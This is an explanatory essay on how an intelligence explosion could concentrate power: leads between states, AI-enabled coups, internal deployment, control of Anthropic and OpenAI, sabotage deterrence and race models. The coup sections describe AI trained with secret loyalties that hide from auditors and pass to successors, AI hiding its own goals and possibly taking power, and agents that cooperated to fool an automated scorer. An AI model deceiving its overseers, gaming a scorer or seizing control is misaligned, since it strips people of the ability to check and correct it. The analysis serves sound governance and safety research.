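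These comparisons could understate the lead, because they start from the day a company releases a model. A company can hold a model back for months, as Anthropic did with Mythos, and during an intelligence explosion it might release nothing. A country that has a model also needs the computers to run it. Mozilla's recommended setup for the open model Kimi K3 uses at least 64 specialised chips, and a country that wanted millions of automated researchers would need far more.

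A lag of a few months would matter more as progress sped up. In the worked example of a software explosion based on Chan and colleagues' figures, software efficiency doubles less than once in the first four months but about four and a half times in the last four. By the end, a follower four months behind would have software less than a twentieth as efficient as the leader's. If the follower's engineers were copying the leader's products at human speed, each product would probably be obsolete before they finished.

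But followers would have AI too, if not the best, and it could help them copy the leader faster. Once the leader's software approached its limits, they could also catch up while the leader was still building factories. The lead in software therefore has to last long enough to become a lead in physical production. A few months may be enough if industry doubles within weeks, but if doubling takes a year, the leader will have only a modest industrial advantage when its software advantage disappears.

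That makes it hard to say how large a lead is enough. Dario Amodei wants democracies to keep their lead over autocracies "as large as possible" so that they can slow down for safety without losing it. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian reports asking people in Washington what counts as far ahead and getting no clear answer.

### Unclaimed resources

The leader could also take resources that nobody yet controls. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that it might secure mineral deposits and the best sites for power stations, cover parts of the high seas with solar panels, or file patents on an unprecedented scale. The largest unclaimed resources are in space, because less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches Earth.

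Their historical comparison is Russia, which increased its territory 50-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900, partly because it had better military technology than its neighbours. Much of Russia's power still comes from that land. In the same way, a country that led in technology for a few decades could keep its advantage after others had learned everything it knew.

Davidson points out that a country with 60% of world output doesn't increase its share by claiming 60% of the solar system. Space would make it dominant only if it took nearly everything, for example because the first country to arrive could keep others out. But even a proportional division could make an existing lead permanent. A country with 90% of world output would normally lose its lead once technology reached its limits and the others caught up. If it had already claimed 90% of the solar system, the others would have far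 fewer resources for catching up.

The slowest step is building an industry in space that can grow without supplies from Earth. Expanding it also takes time. A billion-fold increase in energy use from today's level tak 30 doublings, or 30 years if each takes a year and two and a half years if each takes a month. Other countries would see much of this coming. MacAskill and Moorhouse think these countries would be more likely to intervene if international law clearly forbade exclusive claims, and they want governments to agree on the rules before anyone has a large lead.

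MacAskill and Moorhouse think star systems may be easier to defend than to attack, so settling other stars could make the first claims permanent on a far larger scale. But this doesn't affect whether anyone could dominate Earth within years.

### Political influence

Whoever controls a superintelligence might not need to defeat other countries if they could persuade or bribe them, or make them dependent. A superintelligence could be a better strategist than any government employs, able to play opponents off against each other and find loopholes. Its owner could also offer medicines, weapons or cheap labour to governments that accept the owner's terms. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that a country or coalition much more powerful than the rest of the world combined could become a world government in practice. It would be a singleton even if most of its members had joined voluntarily.

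There is modest evidence that AI can change people's minds. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite an experiment in which short conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by about 20% for a couple of months, apparently because the model gave relevant facts. In another study, each tenfold increase in model size added the same amount to the persuasiveness of political messages, so a far larger model may be only somewhat more persuasive. People might also respond to very persuasive AI by trusting arguments less.

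The slowest step is getting people with authority to act. In the 2020 covid emergency, when nearly everyone wanted a quick decision, an American regulator still held a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine almost a month after the trial results, possibly because it had to announce such meetings 15 days ahead. A parliament deciding whether to give up sovereignty would probably take much longer, unless it already depended on the leader's AI or feared its weapons. Political influence is therefore more likely to add to the other routes than to replace them.

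### What earlier leads achieved

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. Katja Grace (2015) describes the first nuclear weapons as something like 6,000 years of progress in one step. She explains that an amount of explosive that could blow up one tree stump in the year 800 could blow up just over three in the 1930s, and about nine thousand a decade later. Despite this lead, the United States didn't dominate the world, or even stop the Soviet Union from building its own bomb.

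Participants in Grace's discussion disagreed about whether the United States could have used its nuclear monopoly to become dominant. One thought it might have done so by attacking Soviet cities early and then rapidly producing more bombs. Another replied that American bombers might not have got through, and that losing a few cities would not have crippled the Soviet Union, which had already survived losing much of its territory and most of its manufacturing to Germany. Superintelligence would also help its owner invent everything else faster, which the bomb did not. The nuclear monopoly therefore shows that a huge lead in one weapon may not be enough, but it is weaker evidence about a lead in research itself.

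The same discussion covered the Spanish conquests in the Americas, where a few hundred men under Cortés, and later Pizarro, overthrew empires of millions of people. The Spanish owed much of their success to disease and large numbers of local allies. Daniel Kokotajlo argued that this doesn't weaken the comparison, because an AI system could find allies too.

Jumps as large as the nuclear one are rare, but there have been others. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress in history* identifies ten events that each clearly added more than a century of progress at the previous rate on some measure. Such a jump in AI could give one group a lead before others noticed. But AI Impacts' *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* attributes the nuclear jump to the lack of any energy source between chemical and nuclear reactions in strength, and finds no obvious equivalent in AI. If AI keeps improving through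 many smaller steps, the leader's rivals will probably be only a few steps behind when the intelligence explosion starts.

### Could, would and how soon

Someone who could dominate the world would still have to decide to do it. The American government may have left its nuclear advantage unused partly because even a good chance of supremacy wasn't worth the risk of catastrophe. Davidson expects that many Americans would object to shutting other democracies out of trade to dominate them, especially since this would make everyone poorer, including Americans. The prospect of great wealth for all might also make leaders care less about their exact share.

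Fear could lead even leaders who never wanted to rule the world to start a war for domination. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a country whose leaders expect its rivals to develop effective missile defences and feel pressure to strike while it still has the advantage.

What the controllers would have to be willing to do also depends on how much time they have. Within months, they could hardly build a new industrial base, so they would have to rely on hacking, existing weapons and threats. This would require a very large lead in AI and a readiness to risk nuclear war, and there is little evidence that it would work. Within a few years, new factories could produce weapons in large numbers and multiply a country's output several times. Dominance in that time is plausible if industry doubles within a few months and the leader keeps rivals from copying it, but not if industry doubles every year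 and rivals are only a year behind.

Moderate differences in growth add up over decades. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that if the American economy had grown half as fast between 1950 and 2020, it would now be about the size of Germany's. A leader could reach a dominant position this way without any dramatic act, and could then make it permanent in space. But its rivals would also have decades to copy it, form alliances or resist, so the leader would have to keep its restrictions on trade and technology in place through many changes of government. Davidson thinks a small group that had seized control of the United States might make that effort, since it could use obedient AI to run the government and much of the economy.

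## How a few people could gain control inside a company or a government

To use a country's factories or weapons to dominate the world, a small group would first have to take control of the country, or of the company whose AI the country depends on. Small groups have rarely managed this in established democracies, because they need help from many people and some refuse. AI that does the same work without refusing would remove this obstacle, and whoever ran an intelligence explosion would have such AI first.

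### Why rulers need people who can refuse

A dictator depends on soldiers, officials and workers to patrol the streets, collect taxes and run power stations, and any of them can refuse an order, carry it out badly or warn somebody. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar start from this dependence in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but militaries in mature democracies rarely even attempt one. Their soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too.

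In the AXRP podcast episode *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which argues that soldiers want to avoid fighting one another and so side with whoever they think will win. A minority can therefore take over while a majority that dislikes it stands aside. Governing afterwards is harder. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that eventually gave way to a more democratic one because so many parts of society were unhappy with it, and the soldiers needed people's cooperation to keep the country working.

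Suppose that a plot needs 1,000 people and that each has a 1% chance of exposing it, independently of the others. The chance that nobody exposes it is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 23,000. If AI replaces all but ten of those people, the chance rises to 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. Real people influence one another, so the first figure is too low, but a plot that needs fewer people is still much less likely to be exposed.

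AI systems could also refuse to help with a coup. But copies of one model would probably all refuse or all comply, so a few decisions about how to train that model could replace thousands of separate decisions by people. AI could also make a coup harder to reverse. Strikes would lose much of their force if machines could do the strikers' jobs, and the new ruler could eventually replace even the allies who had helped with the coup.

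### AI that answers to an office-holder

The most direct method is to make AI openly loyal to one person. A head of state or a senior military officer could do this with the systems that replace soldiers and officials, and a chief executive could do it with those that replace a company's staff.

For a coup to succeed this way, AI would have to do those jobs without human help, the state would have to use it widely, and it would have to put the person's orders above the law. Rivalry with another country might lead a government to automate its army quickly. Davidson thinks a president could then argue in public that military AI should simply obey the commander-in-chief. He believes this would go against the intention of the US Constitution, but its framers did not plan for an army of robots, so he isn't confident that its text rules one out. The president would not need secrecy or better AI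 than anyone else has.

Today's military AI follows instructions, and human operators are responsible for keeping its use legal. Without the operators, the system would have to judge whether an order is legal. Forethought describes a system that developers train to follow both the law and the head of state, with no clear rule for when they conflict, so it might obey some illegal orders. A clear rule would be hard to write, because in a constitutional crisis the authorities may disagree about what the law requires.

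Davidson and his co-authors propose that military AI should refuse illegal orders and that no individual should control enough of it to stage a coup. Officers could each command a small part of the automated force, or large operations could need approval from several officials, possibly with a court able to veto them. More tentatively, they suggest forbidding fully autonomous weapons from firing on the country's own citizens.

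Dividing command of an AI among several people protects against more threats than requiring the AI to obey the law. In an executive coup, an elected leader removes the checks on their own power, often by filling the courts with supporters and changing the law. Davidson's main example is Venezuela, which had been a democracy for decades but which most observers considered authoritarian by 2020. An AI that obeyed the law would also obey the new law, while the people sharing command might still object.

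Another proposal is for AI companies to write limits on government use into their contracts, because a government can't change a contract by itself. A dispute in early 2026 showed that a government can switch to another supplier instead. After Anthropic resisted the US Defense Department on safety grounds, the department cut its use of Claude and labelled the company a supply chain risk. Within hours OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026). A federal court in California ruled in August that the label was unlawful retaliation, as AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* notes. The ruling helps protect a company that refuses, but contracts can only limit what a government does with AI if all the capable suppliers insist on similar terms.

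### Secret loyalties

A secretly loyal AI would seem to serve its users or the public while working for one person or group. Government officials, senior employees or foreign spies might try to create one, but the main worry is the leaders of AI companies, who have authority over development and may soon need few people to carry it out.

Today, a few people could gain control only if many employees took part or failed to notice. If AI did the research, a chief executive could order openly obedient systems to make their successors secretly loyal to the executive. Those successors could pass the loyalty on, as a misaligned system might pass on its own goals. To affect the government, the loyalty would also have to stay hidden when officials bought the systems or used them to design others. Researchers have built simple demonstration models that hide their aims until they can act on them, but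 their deception is still easy to discover.

Davidson thinks these requirements make a coup technically harder for a company than for a president, who can act in the open. An auditor might discover a model's secret loyalty years later by running a new test on a stored copy. Armed forces would also use hundreds of specialised systems, and military contractors would review their designs, so even a secretly loyal general-purpose model might not give its owner control of those systems.

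Suppose auditors have a 10% chance of finding a secret loyalty in each of ten generations of AI. If the chances are independent, the loyalty has a 35% chance of passing all ten audits. But if the auditors' methods can't detect it at all, ten audits are no better than one. This could easily happen during an intelligence explosion, when the company would have much better AI than the auditors.

As their main safeguard, Davidson and his co-authors propose that outsiders audit AI models for hidden objectives, with access to the models' internal workings, training data and code. They also want different human teams to control different stages of development, even after AI could do all the work, and armed forces to use AI from several independent companies. Separate teams would bring back some of the people who could refuse to help a few others take control. They would also slow development, so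 a company in a race would be tempted to do without them.

### Exclusive access to the strongest systems

A few people might have access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking or weapons research. Executives at the company developing it would have this access almost by default. To get it, a head of state would have to intervene in the company or bring AI development under government control.

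To gain control, a small group would need its AI project to have a large lead over rivals, and access to the AI within the project would have to be limited to a few people. Forethought expects the number of leading projects to fall, because training is becoming more expensive and the first company to automate its research could pull away from the others. Competition currently makes a large lead harder to achieve, since openly available models have trailed the best closed ones by only a few months. A government could reduce competition by merging the leading projects. The merged project might be more secure and less rushed, but nobody outside it would have comparable AI to act as a check on it.

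A project could restrict access to its models for good reasons. In September 2026 OpenAI said it would at first limit the strongest hacking abilities of its Astra model to trusted testers (Axios, *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*, 2026). This makes it harder for criminals to misuse the model. But if a company keeps adding restrictions and its leaders exempt themselves, they could end up the only people with full access. The leaders might also need fewer of the researchers who now use the strongest models in their work.

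One proposal is to share each AI ability with several parties, but not always with the public. Employees and auditors would have AI that is good at AI research, so that they could look for secret loyalties. People who protect critical systems would get hacking abilities first. Several government bodies would oversee military research. Advice on strategy would usually be available to everyone, since it is most dangerous when only one side has it. Companies could also ban everyone from using a dangerous ability, but this would make matters worse if only the chief executive could get around the ban.

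Davidson finds it much less clear that a president could carry out a coup with only exclusive access to superior AI than with an army of loyal machines. He thinks the president would mostly use that access to get loyal AI into the government and the army. Safeguards against openly or secretly loyal AI would therefore also help protect against exclusive access.

The paper acknowledges that a determined leader could remove many of these safeguards. It argues that other powerful people would resist some of the changes, and that many potential usurpers are opportunists who would act only if they had an easy chance. That seems reasonable for a chief executive who has never thought about a coup, but it is less reassuring about a head of state who has already spent years removing other checks.

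### Could the AI keep the power for itself?

An AI that can seize a country for someone might be able to keep it for itself. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Davidson for AXRP, argued that this should deter company leaders. If they can train an AI to hide its loyalty to them, the same AI might be hiding goals of its own. In his example, a leader who is 95% sure that the AI has no such goals still takes a one-in-20 chance of handing the world to a misaligned AI, which is a large risk for someone who already has a comfortable life.

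Davidson first replies that an AI may be able to deceive without wanting to. A company's own tests might give it good evidence that its AI is loyal, even though the AI could fool outsiders. He also expects deliberate secret loyalties to become possible before AI can successfully hide its own aims. A huge number of AI systems could work out together how to hide a deliberate loyalty, while a single system hiding its own aims would have to work out for itself how to pass tests it had never seen.

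The Hugging Face incident is some evidence against that order. OpenAI's agents cooperated to fool an automated scorer, though nobody had trained them to do so. But they made little effort to hide from human investigators, which is far from the long deception Davidson has in mind.

Davidson also argues that companies will spread their AI widely anyway, so a leader who plans a coup would only slightly increase the risk of an AI takeover. Filan pointed out that the leader would probably have to put the AI into the armed forces faster than rivals. Davidson hadn't thought of this and agreed that worries about misalignment could make such a leader hesitate.

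If the leader wrongly believes the AI is loyal, the coup can still succeed at first, and the AI can take over from the leader later. The public loses power in either case, although it may matter a great deal who ends up with it. The objection is a good reason to doubt that a usurper would stay in power, but a weaker reason to expect that nobody will try. The risk would deter cautious leaders who know that alignment is unsolved, but not overconfident ones. If researchers solved alignment and everybody knew it, cautious leaders would lose this reason to hold back.

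### When elections continue but decide little

A group could also gain most of the power in a democracy without a coup. Hadshar gave 80,000 Hours an example of how this might happen. In this scenario, the United States still holds elections, but small groups within the parties choose the candidates with the help of biased AI from large technology companies. Hardly anyone has a job, and voters support whoever offers the best benefits. A few very rich people decide foreign policy, major investments and what the public hears.

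The main cause in this scenario is that people's labour loses its value. Workers can now withhold their labour, and nobody can seize it, so even those without savings have some influence. Once AI does all valuable work, most people would have much less to bargain with. Governments might also come to depend on taxes from AI companies instead of citizens. Forethought compares this to the "resource curse", in which governments funded by oil or minerals become less accountable to the public.

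The owners of AI would also gain influence, because they could expand their workforce without recruiting people. A billionaire who wants a million more workers today has to find people with the right skills, persuade them to do the job and organise them. With AI, the billionaire could buy computing power to run more copies of a system, then use the money those copies earn to buy more computing power. Companies could use these workforces to influence public opinion or to make deals with officials and rivals. Hadshar expects large gaps between AI developers even without a big intelligence explosion, but an explosion would widen them.

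Much of this is familiar, since companies already influence politics and industrialisation made factory owners rich. Hadshar agrees, and would expect only moderate concentration of power if AI stopped improving now. Her prediction of more extreme concentration depends on AI doing nearly all human work, which no earlier technology has done.

Voters would also keep their legal powers. A parliament could tax AI companies, break them up or take them over, as long as officials obeyed it. For Hadshar's scenario to last, most people would have to be content with it or not understand it. She considers the lack of understanding a serious danger, because technology might change too fast for people to follow and powerful groups might deliberately confuse them.

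This kind of change would be hard to date or prove, because there might be no single event that anyone could object to. One sign would be that governments stopped adopting policies that most voters wanted but AI companies opposed. One such defeat for voters would mean little, because companies already win political fights today, but an unbroken series would suggest that elections no longer decided much.

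### What outsiders would see

People can respond to a growing concentration of power only if they notice it. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Behind Closed Doors* that people might not notice, because companies will first use their most advanced AI through internal deployment, where only the organisation that developed a system can use it. A company could use its best model to automate the work of its scarce researchers, and could hide the model's abilities from competitors by not selling it. Some models might never leave the company. An intelligence explosion could then give the company economic and political power without any outsider noticing.

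Companies already have models that the public cannot use. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed one called Model 2, which its staff used heavily for coding, other agent work and generating data. It had no plans to release Model 2, and told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions it doesn't intend to release. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the model was noticeably better at many internal tasks, but the improvement was smaller than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos.

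The gap seems to have grown since then. According to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*, Axios reported on November 24 that Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models far more capable than their public ones. Axios cited more than two dozen people familiar with internal discussions. A mathematician at Anthropic had used an unreleased Anthropic model to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, and an unreleased OpenAI model had helped prove hundreds of other mathematical results. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* says that staff were debating whether to keep future leading models internal, and whether to train new ones at all.

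The proofs show that the internal models are very good at mathematics, but not how far ahead they are at strategy or persuasion, which would matter more for gaining political power. The employees' reason for considering internal use was also safety, since researchers had not found reliable ways to control the models. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. Keeping it internal may not protect the public from the company's leaders either, because holding models back for even a few months near the end of a software explosion would leave the public's software far behind the company's.

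Outsiders have so far learned about these models because Anthropic published a report and people familiar with the discussions spoke to journalists. Anthropic can stop publishing, and an automated research department would have far fewer employees who could talk to journalists. What outsiders have learned so far is therefore weak evidence that the public would hear about an intelligence explosion in time.

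Stix and colleagues want companies to decide in advance who may use their most advanced internal systems and for what purposes. A dedicated team would monitor that use, an oversight board would supervise it, and companies would tell selected government agencies what the systems can do. New laws may not always be necessary. Stix and colleagues examined more than 20 existing and proposed legal texts in the United States and the European Union and found that most use the word "deploy" in a way that could cover internal use. A court or regulator would still have to accept that reading and know that the system existed.

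### Who formally controls Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic became a publicly traded company on November 19, 2026, but its public shareholders have little say. Its seven founders' company, Founder LLC, holds one special share with 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters. Each founder has one vote on how to use that share, so any four of them can decide. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, owns only about 3.2% of the class of shares sold to the public, and the other founders have similar stakes. The Straits Times contrasts this arrangement with SpaceX, where Elon Musk holds most of the power alone.

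A separate Long-Term Benefit Trust, not the founders, elects and can remove four of Anthropic's seven directors. The trust should have five trustees, who have no financial interest in the company. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the trust cannot dismiss Amodei directly, but it can replace directors who refuse to do so. When the trust is at full strength, the 12 trustees and directors will hold the most important votes at Anthropic.

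According to Anthropic's filing of October 26, once most of the founders have gone, their special share disappears and the board divides into three groups of directors with three-year terms, which makes a quick takeover by outside investors harder. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* adds that the trust's power exempts Anthropic from the usual stock exchange rule that only independent directors may sit on the nominating committee. Anthropic is using the exemption to give a committee seat to Daniela Amodei, its president and Dario Amodei's sister.

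At OpenAI, a non-profit foundation controls the commercial company. It owns 26% of the company, a smaller share than its power suggests, since it also appoints and removes every director. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*, compares the two companies:

| Question | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the directors? | The trust chooses four, and the founders' majority vote decides the other three | The foundation chooses all of them |
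| Who decides whether a model is safe to release? | The prospectus does not make this clear | The chief executive or a delegate, but the foundation's safety committee can halt a release |
| Why might the overseers lack independence? | The founders helped to choose the first trustees | Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board |

Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, calls Anthropic's trust "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". OpenAI has tried to reduce the overlap between its boards. Zico Kolter, who heads its safety committee, sits only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano is a director of the foundation and can attend the company's board meetings without voting.

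The committee can halt releases, but an intelligence explosion could take place entirely inside the company, with models that nobody ever proposes to release. To control it, the committee would also need power over internal training and use.

### Would formal control survive an explosion?

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board used its formal power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Employees revolted, investors including Microsoft pressured the board, and Altman was back within five days. Two of the three directors who had fired him resigned, as TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* recounts. An independent review later found that the board had fired him because of a breakdown in trust, not concern about AI safety.

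OpenAI's board had the legal right to dismiss Altman but could not run the company without its staff. If AI did most of the research, an employee revolt would matter less. That could help a board trying to remove a chief executive, or a chief executive trying to ignore the board. Whoever the AI systems obeyed during the dispute would probably win. A board would therefore keep its authority only if the company had designed the systems beforehand to stop taking orders from a dismissed executive.

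Delay would also help the person already giving the orders. Five days is about a third of the time the ninth doubling takes in the worked example, so the company's AI could improve considerably while the directors and their lawyers argued. Courts are even slower. *OpenAI files for IPO* (Eadicicco and Duffy, 2026) reports that Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which could have changed its leadership, failed in 2026 because he had brought it too late, and that his lawyer planned to appeal.

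Directors and trustees also need to know when to act. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that it is hard to judge how well such companies are governed because they have to publish so little. Directors and trustees see more than the public does, but much of their information comes from the executives they oversee, and during an intelligence explosion the executives' AI might write most of it.

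Anthropic's 12 voters and OpenAI's foundation could keep real control if they had their own technical staff, AI from another developer to check what the company told them, and a way to stop internal work without the chief executive's help. Without these, they might still elect directors while a few executives decided what the most capable systems did.

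## How rival states and governments could respond

Governments, as well as a company's directors, might try to stop the company from using an intelligence explosion to gain power. Foreign governments could sabotage the project, steal from it or race against it, and the company's own government could take its models away. Chan and colleagues think an explosion could turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, and that rivals who foresee this might threaten or attack the leader before that happens.

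### A threat whether or not the leader keeps control

The best-known analysis of this problem is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. It describes the dilemma of a state that is behind in AI. Suppose Chinese intelligence learns that an American company is about to let AI do all its research. If the company loses control of the resulting AI, the AI could endanger China along with everyone else. If the company keeps control, the United States might gain weapons that make China's nuclear deterrent useless. In both cases, China would be safer if the project failed.

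Progress on alignment would not reassure China much, since it would mainly make American control of a superintelligence more likely. American promises would not reassure China much either. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) doubt that Russia would be reassured if America promised to use a superintelligence only for peaceful purposes. Even America's allies, who have less to fear from American success, would have good reason to worry about a loss of control.

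### How deterrence by sabotage would work

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect states in this position to threaten each other's projects. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. It would work in four steps:

1. A state watches its rivals' chips, data centres and leading scientists, through espionage at first and through agreed inspections if it can get them.
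2. It tells its rivals what it will not tolerate. The main example is a fleet of thousands of AI systems doing AI research without people.
3. If a rival goes ahead anyway, the state sabotages the project, first in secret, for example by corrupting a model during training, and then through open cyberattacks.
4. If that fails, it attacks data centres physically, and may finally threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI.

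Mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) relies on disabling a project before it succeeds, unlike nuclear deterrence, which relies on retaliation after an attack. Escalating gradually gives the rival several chances to back down. Under the proposal, states would build data centres far from cities and agree on how to distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary services, to keep any fighting limited.

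Hendrycks and Khoja argue that AI projects are currently easy targets. Large data centres give off too much heat to hide easily underground, most companies have poor security, and the supply of advanced chips depends on a few vulnerable firms. A company could protect itself better, but this would take time and money it needs to compete.

*Superintelligence Strategy* presents MAIM as a prediction of what states will do and denies that it advocates attacks, but it also recommends ways to make the arrangement more stable. The prediction is easier to believe than the recommendations, because states probably will spy on and interfere with a project they fear. Whether this interference would prevent an intelligence explosion, or a war, depends on what they can see and destroy.

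### What a rival could see from outside

A software intelligence explosion would be hard to detect because it needs no new chips or buildings. Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that chips, computing power and data centres are unreliable signs of progress, and that new algorithms and more efficient use of data may matter as much. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, senior American officials said they were surprised by what the company had achieved with relatively little computing power.

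Wrongly concluding that a rival is close to superintelligence is also dangerous. In Arnold's example, American analysts draw this conclusion about China because it is stockpiling chips, when it is preparing a national cloud computing service. Suppose an agency watches 20 foreign projects, one of which has automated its research. If the agency recognises that project 90% of the time and wrongly suspects each of the others 10% of the time, it should expect 0.9 correct alarms and 1.9 false ones. About a third of its alarms would be correct, but any alarm, true or false, might lead to an attack.

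Inspections would reduce these errors, and Hendrycks and Khoja think the threat of sabotage would persuade states to accept them. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objects that this is circular. A state needs inspections to know when a rival has crossed the line, but it can get them only by threatening to punish a rival for crossing it. To avoid this, a state might have to threaten things it can already see, such as ordinary data centres, which would be much more provocative.

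### Where to draw the line

Nuclear deterrence has an obvious trigger, because a missile attack is hard to mistake for routine activity. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, point out that AI development has nothing comparable. A country could move towards superintelligence in steps that are each too small to justify an attack, which strategists call salami slicing. A rival government that wanted to act before Claude led all of Anthropic's research would have no obvious reason to act at 26%, the share Claude led in August, rather than at 40% or 70%.

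Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can work without an exact threshold. No country has brought down the American power grid with a cyberattack, although the United States has never specified exactly how it would respond. But a grid attack is a single event that everyone would notice, while a company could automate the last tenth of its research without outsiders knowing.

Critics also dispute how much time a rival would have. David Abecassis argues that the explosion might take only days or weeks, while Hendrycks and Khoja cite projections of months to years. In the worked example based on Chan and colleagues' figures, it takes 17 months, which supports Hendrycks and Khoja. A rival that detected full automation within a few months could then still respond, but one that took a year to be sure would have only about five months left.

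### What sabotage could achieve

MIRI doubts that sabotage could do more than delay a project. Developers keep earlier versions of a model, so they can go back to one and continue if someone corrupts its training. Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's nuclear programme, was unusually successful for a cyberweapon, but it probably damaged only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. Computing for AI may be spread over many sites with different equipment and owners, and staff could switch off machines before an attack reached them all. In the strategy exercises that MIRI describes, American and Chinese players regularly sabotaged each other's projects, and both continued more slowly.

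Developers could also make their projects harder to attack by spreading out the computing or moving it underground. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became very resistant to cyberattack, missiles would be the only threat left, and deterrence would become dangerously unstable. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is more hopeful, since states could deliberately keep their projects visible and vulnerable. But a state that expected to win would have little reason to leave its project exposed.

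Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, question whether the threat of attack gives a state any reason to stop, since it loses its project whether it gives it up or a rival destroys it. It might as well carry on and hope that the attack fails. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would still push the state towards less provocative research methods and make it spend money on defence. This is reasonable, but it describes a slower, more secretive race, which is less than the stability the proposal promises.

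MIRI instead proposes drawing the line much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power, because outsiders can see these and damage from sabotage would take longer to repair. A state would then have to threaten useful AI development as well as dangerous projects. It would also have to be sure enough of the danger to risk a conflict years before superintelligence existed.

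### When a state might attack first

Suppose a state's leaders consider foreign domination half as bad as nuclear war. They think a missile strike has a 50% chance of stopping the rival's project and a 10% chance of starting a nuclear war. The strike is worth the risk only if they put the chance of domination without it above 40%, the point at which the expected harm it prevents (0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5) equals the expected harm it causes (0.1). If the strike has only a 25% chance of success, the chance of domination must be above 80%. Few governments would be that sure about a technology that doesn't exist yet.

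History suggests that most would wait. Mowshowitz notes that states have rarely carried out such strikes, even when they would have made strategic sense, and that North Korea correctly bet that nobody would go far enough to stop it from getting nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. But Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, so its case is a poor guide to an attack on the United States or China. Wildeford and Delaney add that a 2018 American policy document allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might rather risk American domination than nuclear war.

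Fear could still overcome this caution. Arnold describes a spiral in which each side expects the other to attack once it suspects a breakthrough, and so wants to attack first. States with weak AI programmes might be the most dangerous. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that Russia, for example, might prefer a preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models.

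### Why racing for control makes control less likely

A state that can't stop its rival may try to overtake it. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled this choice in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). In their model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

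A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's safe victory at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins. If e is 1, it thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster, as in the Cold War slogan "better dead than red".

Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by Δ (delta). If the leader chooses safety level s, the other team can let it win, which is worth s(1 − e). Or it can reduce its own safety to just below s − Δ and win itself, which is worth about s − Δ. It will let the leader win only if

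s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, or s ≤ Δ/e

The leader can therefore adopt a safety level equal to its lead divided by enmity (Δ/e), up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the safety level is 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60%. Doubling the lead would reduce that chance to 20%. If enmity fell to 0.2, the leader could take every precaution even with the original lead of 0.2.

Teams may know less than this. If they know nobody's capability, including their own, each chooses s = μ/(ne). If each knows only its own, it chooses s = c/(1 + (n − 1)e). Both are again limited to 1. The table shows the average chance of disaster when μ is 2, so that differences in capability can outweigh differences in safety:

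| Teams and enmity | Teams know no capabilities | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity usually raise the risk. So does more information about the teams' capabilities, which Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found surprising. A team that doesn't know where it stands can't tell whether taking a risk would change the result, but one that knows it is slightly behind can see exactly how much safety to give up. Information sometimes lowers the risk, however. If μ is 1 and e is 0.5, two teams face a 56% risk when each knows only its own capability, and 42% when each also knows the other's. Adding a team can also reduce the risk slightly if enmity is very low, because the winner is then likely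 to be more capable and can take more precautions.

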